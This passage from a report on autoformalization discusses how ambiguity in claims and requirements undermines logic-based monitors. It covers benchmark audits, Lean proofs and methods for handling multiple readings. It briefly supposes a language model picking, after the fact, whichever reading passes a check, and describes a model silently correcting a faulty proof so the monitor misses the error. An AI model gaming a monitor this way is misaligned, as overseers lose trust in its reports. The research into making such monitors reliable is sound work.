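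The second reading also creates a problem that the engine can't detect. Claim H is that pump 2 averaged 40 kilowatts while running. Suppose the language model calculated this by dividing the pump's energy use for March by all 744 hours in the month. If the pump stopped for the whole of 9 March, it ran for at most 720 hours, so the average was at least 41.3 kilowatts. The calculation relies on the strict reading of C, but only the loose reading removes the conflict with the meter.

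A careful translator would therefore record two claims, "Pump 2 was in service throughout March" and "Pump 2 ran for 744 hours". D contradicts only the second. H depends on the second claim too, so it would lose its support if the monitor accepted the meter reading.

### How well people and models notice ambiguity

Someone has to notice that "ran all March" has two readings before any of this can happen. People seem to do this fairly well when they see the readings side by side. Liu and colleagues asked nine crowdworkers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On ambiguous sentences, their agreement scored 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose to 0.67 when explicit versions replaced the ambiguous sentences, so ambiguity caused much of the original disagreement.

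The workers accepted 96.7% of the correct readings as possible, but they also accepted 46.7% of the distractor paraphrases. Recognizing a plausible reading is also easier than thinking of one. In the same study, GPT-4 had to write the different readings itself, and human judges considered its answers correct in 32% of cases. The dataset's corresponding figure of about 90% measures how often crowdworkers agreed with readings that linguists had written, so it doesn't show how well people would have done GPT-4's task.

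GPT-4 is now an old model, and later evidence is patchy. In a small test from *Correct-Detect* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B detected at most 21% of the ambiguous AmbiEnt items, even when asked directly whether a sentence was ambiguous. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on ambiguous requests without warning them. They tended to answer, often on a wrong assumption, instead of asking what the user meant. They may have noticed the ambiguity, but a translator that behaves this way would enter one reading without noting the others.

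Even experts disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers with training in logic check two widely used collections of sentences and formulas. A sentence counted as ambiguous if it had several defensible formulas that were not equivalent, even with a fixed vocabulary. Before discussing their answers, the reviewers disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of the FOLIO entries and 13% of the MALLS entries. So there is no perfectly clear standard for a monitor that flags ambiguous sentences.

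### Tests of whether a formula means what the sentence means

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, distinguish sameness of meaning from the computable test used in its place. A formula can pass such a test and still have the wrong meaning.

All 64 dialysis requirements passed a round-trip test like the one Amrollahi and colleagues use, but such a test can miss an error in the first translation. If the temperature requirement was meant to include 33°C and 40°C but the translator wrote 33 < t < 40, the model could put this into words as "above 33 and below 40" and then translate those words back into the same formula.

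Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, avoid that problem by starting from formulas that a program generates, so the intended meaning is known exactly. A faulty round trip can then pass only if two errors cancel out. If p is the chance of a correct translation into English, q the chance of a correct translation back, and h the chance that a second error happens to restore the original formula, the probability of a false pass is

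(1 − p) × (1 − q) × h.

With p and q at 90% and h at 10%, the result is 0.1%. The calculation treats the errors as independent and leaves out the monitor's first step, translating a person's sentence into a formula.

Another test compares the translator's formula with one that an expert has approved. The two reviewers found wrong formulas in about 42% of the entries they checked in each collection. The sentences were ambiguous in 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries. When Brunello and colleagues corrected the FOLIO formulas and vocabulary, the measured accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open model, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, which means that many of its apparent errors had been errors in the answer key.

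FOLIO also labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises. z3's answers on the original formulas differed from these labels in 18% of cases, mostly because the formulas were faulty. So a solver can return many wrong verdicts even when people wrote the formulas.

Specifications for software have similar problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks. For each task, a model reads an English description, writes a specification in Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs), and has to prove it equivalent to a reference specification. They found 80 of the references arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Common mistakes included writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In 13 more tasks, the reference was sound but the English allowed a different reading.

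An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 still proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. The proofs were valid, but the programs met the wrong requirements. Sosso and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's test treats two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one. VERIMED's pairwise comparison has the same weakness, though its separate consistency check would reveal an impossible requirement.

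### A proof that corrects the argument it translates

A translator can also change an argument without changing its conclusion. In 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies two intermediate bounds that differ between the two versions. For one bound, OpenAI's paper controls m derivatives of a function's output using m + 4 derivatives of its input, while the Lean version needs m + 5. For the other, both the bound and the argument behind it differ.

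The Lean proof establishes the theorem despite these differences, but Lean has not checked every step as the paper presents it. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the steps in the paper are wrong.

In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. The conclusion was true, but the translation had removed the error that a monitor checking the reasoning should have found.

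Lean can also accept a statement about something that doesn't exist. Another example defines a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the standard Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean still accepts later proofs about "the smallest n". Similarly, a report might mention "the day pump 2 failed" when the pump never failed.

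Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always determine whether a definition of this kind refers to anything, and conclude that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. But a translator can leave the question open and record "such a number exists" as an assumption, which an auditor can see and dispute. Ambiguities in ordinary reports and requirements are rarely this hard to resolve, since the author can often say what a sentence means.

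### Asking what the sentence means

The most direct way to resolve an ambiguity is to ask whoever wrote the requirement. A solver can make this easier by finding a concrete case where two readings give different results. An engineer can then answer a question like "Is exactly 33°C allowed?" without knowing any logic.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that asks such questions about Java programs. In one example, two formulas describe what a list should contain after a program inserts an element. They differ only when the element is "null", Java's value for "no object", so Monty asks the user about that case. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the translator, Monty raised the share of its answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset. That gain includes the effect of filtering the formulas before asking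 anything. The "user" was a program that knew the right answer, so real users would probably help less.

Asking the author which reading was meant works only if the tool has found both readings and the author is available. It is also less useful when the author is a language model, because a model that explains afterwards that "ran all March" allowed for stoppages may just be choosing the reading that passes the check. The monitor should make the model replace the sentence with an explicit one and then check the new claim from the beginning.

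### Keeping several formalizations

A monitor can also keep every plausible reading and run the engine on each. In the pump example, the output figure E is acceptable under both readings of "ran all March" because the invoice supports it. Nobody needs to settle the ambiguity to approve E, but C and H need attention.

Acar and Goldweber developed a more systematic version at AWS in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). A language model proposes several formulas for a sentence, and a solver orders them by logical strength. For "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", the strongest candidates require certificates from both sides plus a second safeguard. A weaker one requires only the certificates, and the weakest accepts any valid credentials.

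Which formula is safe depends on its use. A formula the service enforces must be at least as strong as the intended rule, or violations will get through, while one a customer relies on must be no stronger than the rule, or the customer will assume too much. A language model compares neighboring formulas to find the weakest one that is safe to enforce and the strongest one that is safe to rely on. The method then returns a formula for the situations that remain undecided, which for the temperature requirement would be exactly 33°C and 40°C.

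In 20 cases that experts judged, every choice was safe, while a majority vote among the formulas was unsafe in 25%. In another 152 cases, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only choices that another language model had flagged. The safety guarantee also depends on the language model never wrongly accepting a comparison.

A monitor could apply the same principle by relying on the weakest reading of its evidence and requiring proof of the strongest reading of each claim. It would take the log to mean only that pump 2 was in service during March, and would approve C only with proof that the pump never stopped. It would flag C and H but approve E. This cautious policy would also delay many claims that are true as their authors meant them.

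Keeping every reading can take a lot of computation, because the combinations multiply as they do in de Kleer's labels. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 5% of the sentences in one collection each had at least 650,000 possible analyses, counting every order of the quantifiers. A long list can still miss the intended reading. In the CLEVER audit, Claude wrote 290 candidate specifications for tasks where its earlier attempt had not matched the reference, and only 15 matched, partly because many of those references were themselves wrong.

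### Graded links

Another option is to score each link instead of recording it as present or absent. This suits vague words like "often", whose meaning is a matter of degree. It works less well when a sentence has two distinct readings, because the score mixes them.

In the earlier ArgLLM calculation for C, the log's support was 0.8 and the meter's attack was 0.9. The table shows how C's strength changes if the monitor gives each interpretation a probability of one half and therefore halves the attack.

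| Treatment of "ran all March" | Strength of the attack | Strength of C | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump never stopped | 0.9 | 0.45 | false |
| Stoppages allowed | 0 | 0.9 | true |
| Each reading has a probability of one half | 0.45 | 0.675 | true |

C passes in the graded version, although it fails under one of its two readings. The score of 0.675 is wrong under either reading, and it doesn't show that the verdict depends on the meaning of two words. The formula that Acar and Goldweber compute is more useful here because it shows which situations are in dispute.

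*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links parts of a mathematical text to parts of its formalization and similarly labels a link "undecidable" when reasonable readings lead to different judgments. A score could still help decide which of these links a person should look at first.

### Restricted vocabularies

Translators make fewer arbitrary choices when they have to use a fixed glossary. In their survey of first-order formalization, Brunello and colleagues recommend supplying one when comparing formulas. They show how vocabularies can differ with the example "Every student passed some exam". One vocabulary has separate symbols for students, exams and passing. Another has a single symbol for "passed some exam", so it can't express which exam a student passed. A third includes grades. All three can represent the sentence correctly, but they support different conclusions.

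A shared vocabulary mainly prevents errors such as giving one claim two names or two claims the same name. It does less to resolve ambiguity about boundaries, scope and implied meaning. VERIMED used a fixed vocabulary and still flagged 12 requirements. The *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* audit also included 213 answers to textbook logic exercises, with formulas that instructors had validated. None of the formulas was wrong, but Brunello and colleagues considered 18 of the sentences ambiguous.

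The restrictions also limit what the monitor can check. VERIMED's variables describe the machine at a single moment, so it can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump stop and remain stopped. In the test with 64 altered requirements, VERIMED missed only one fault, a change that its vocabulary could not express.
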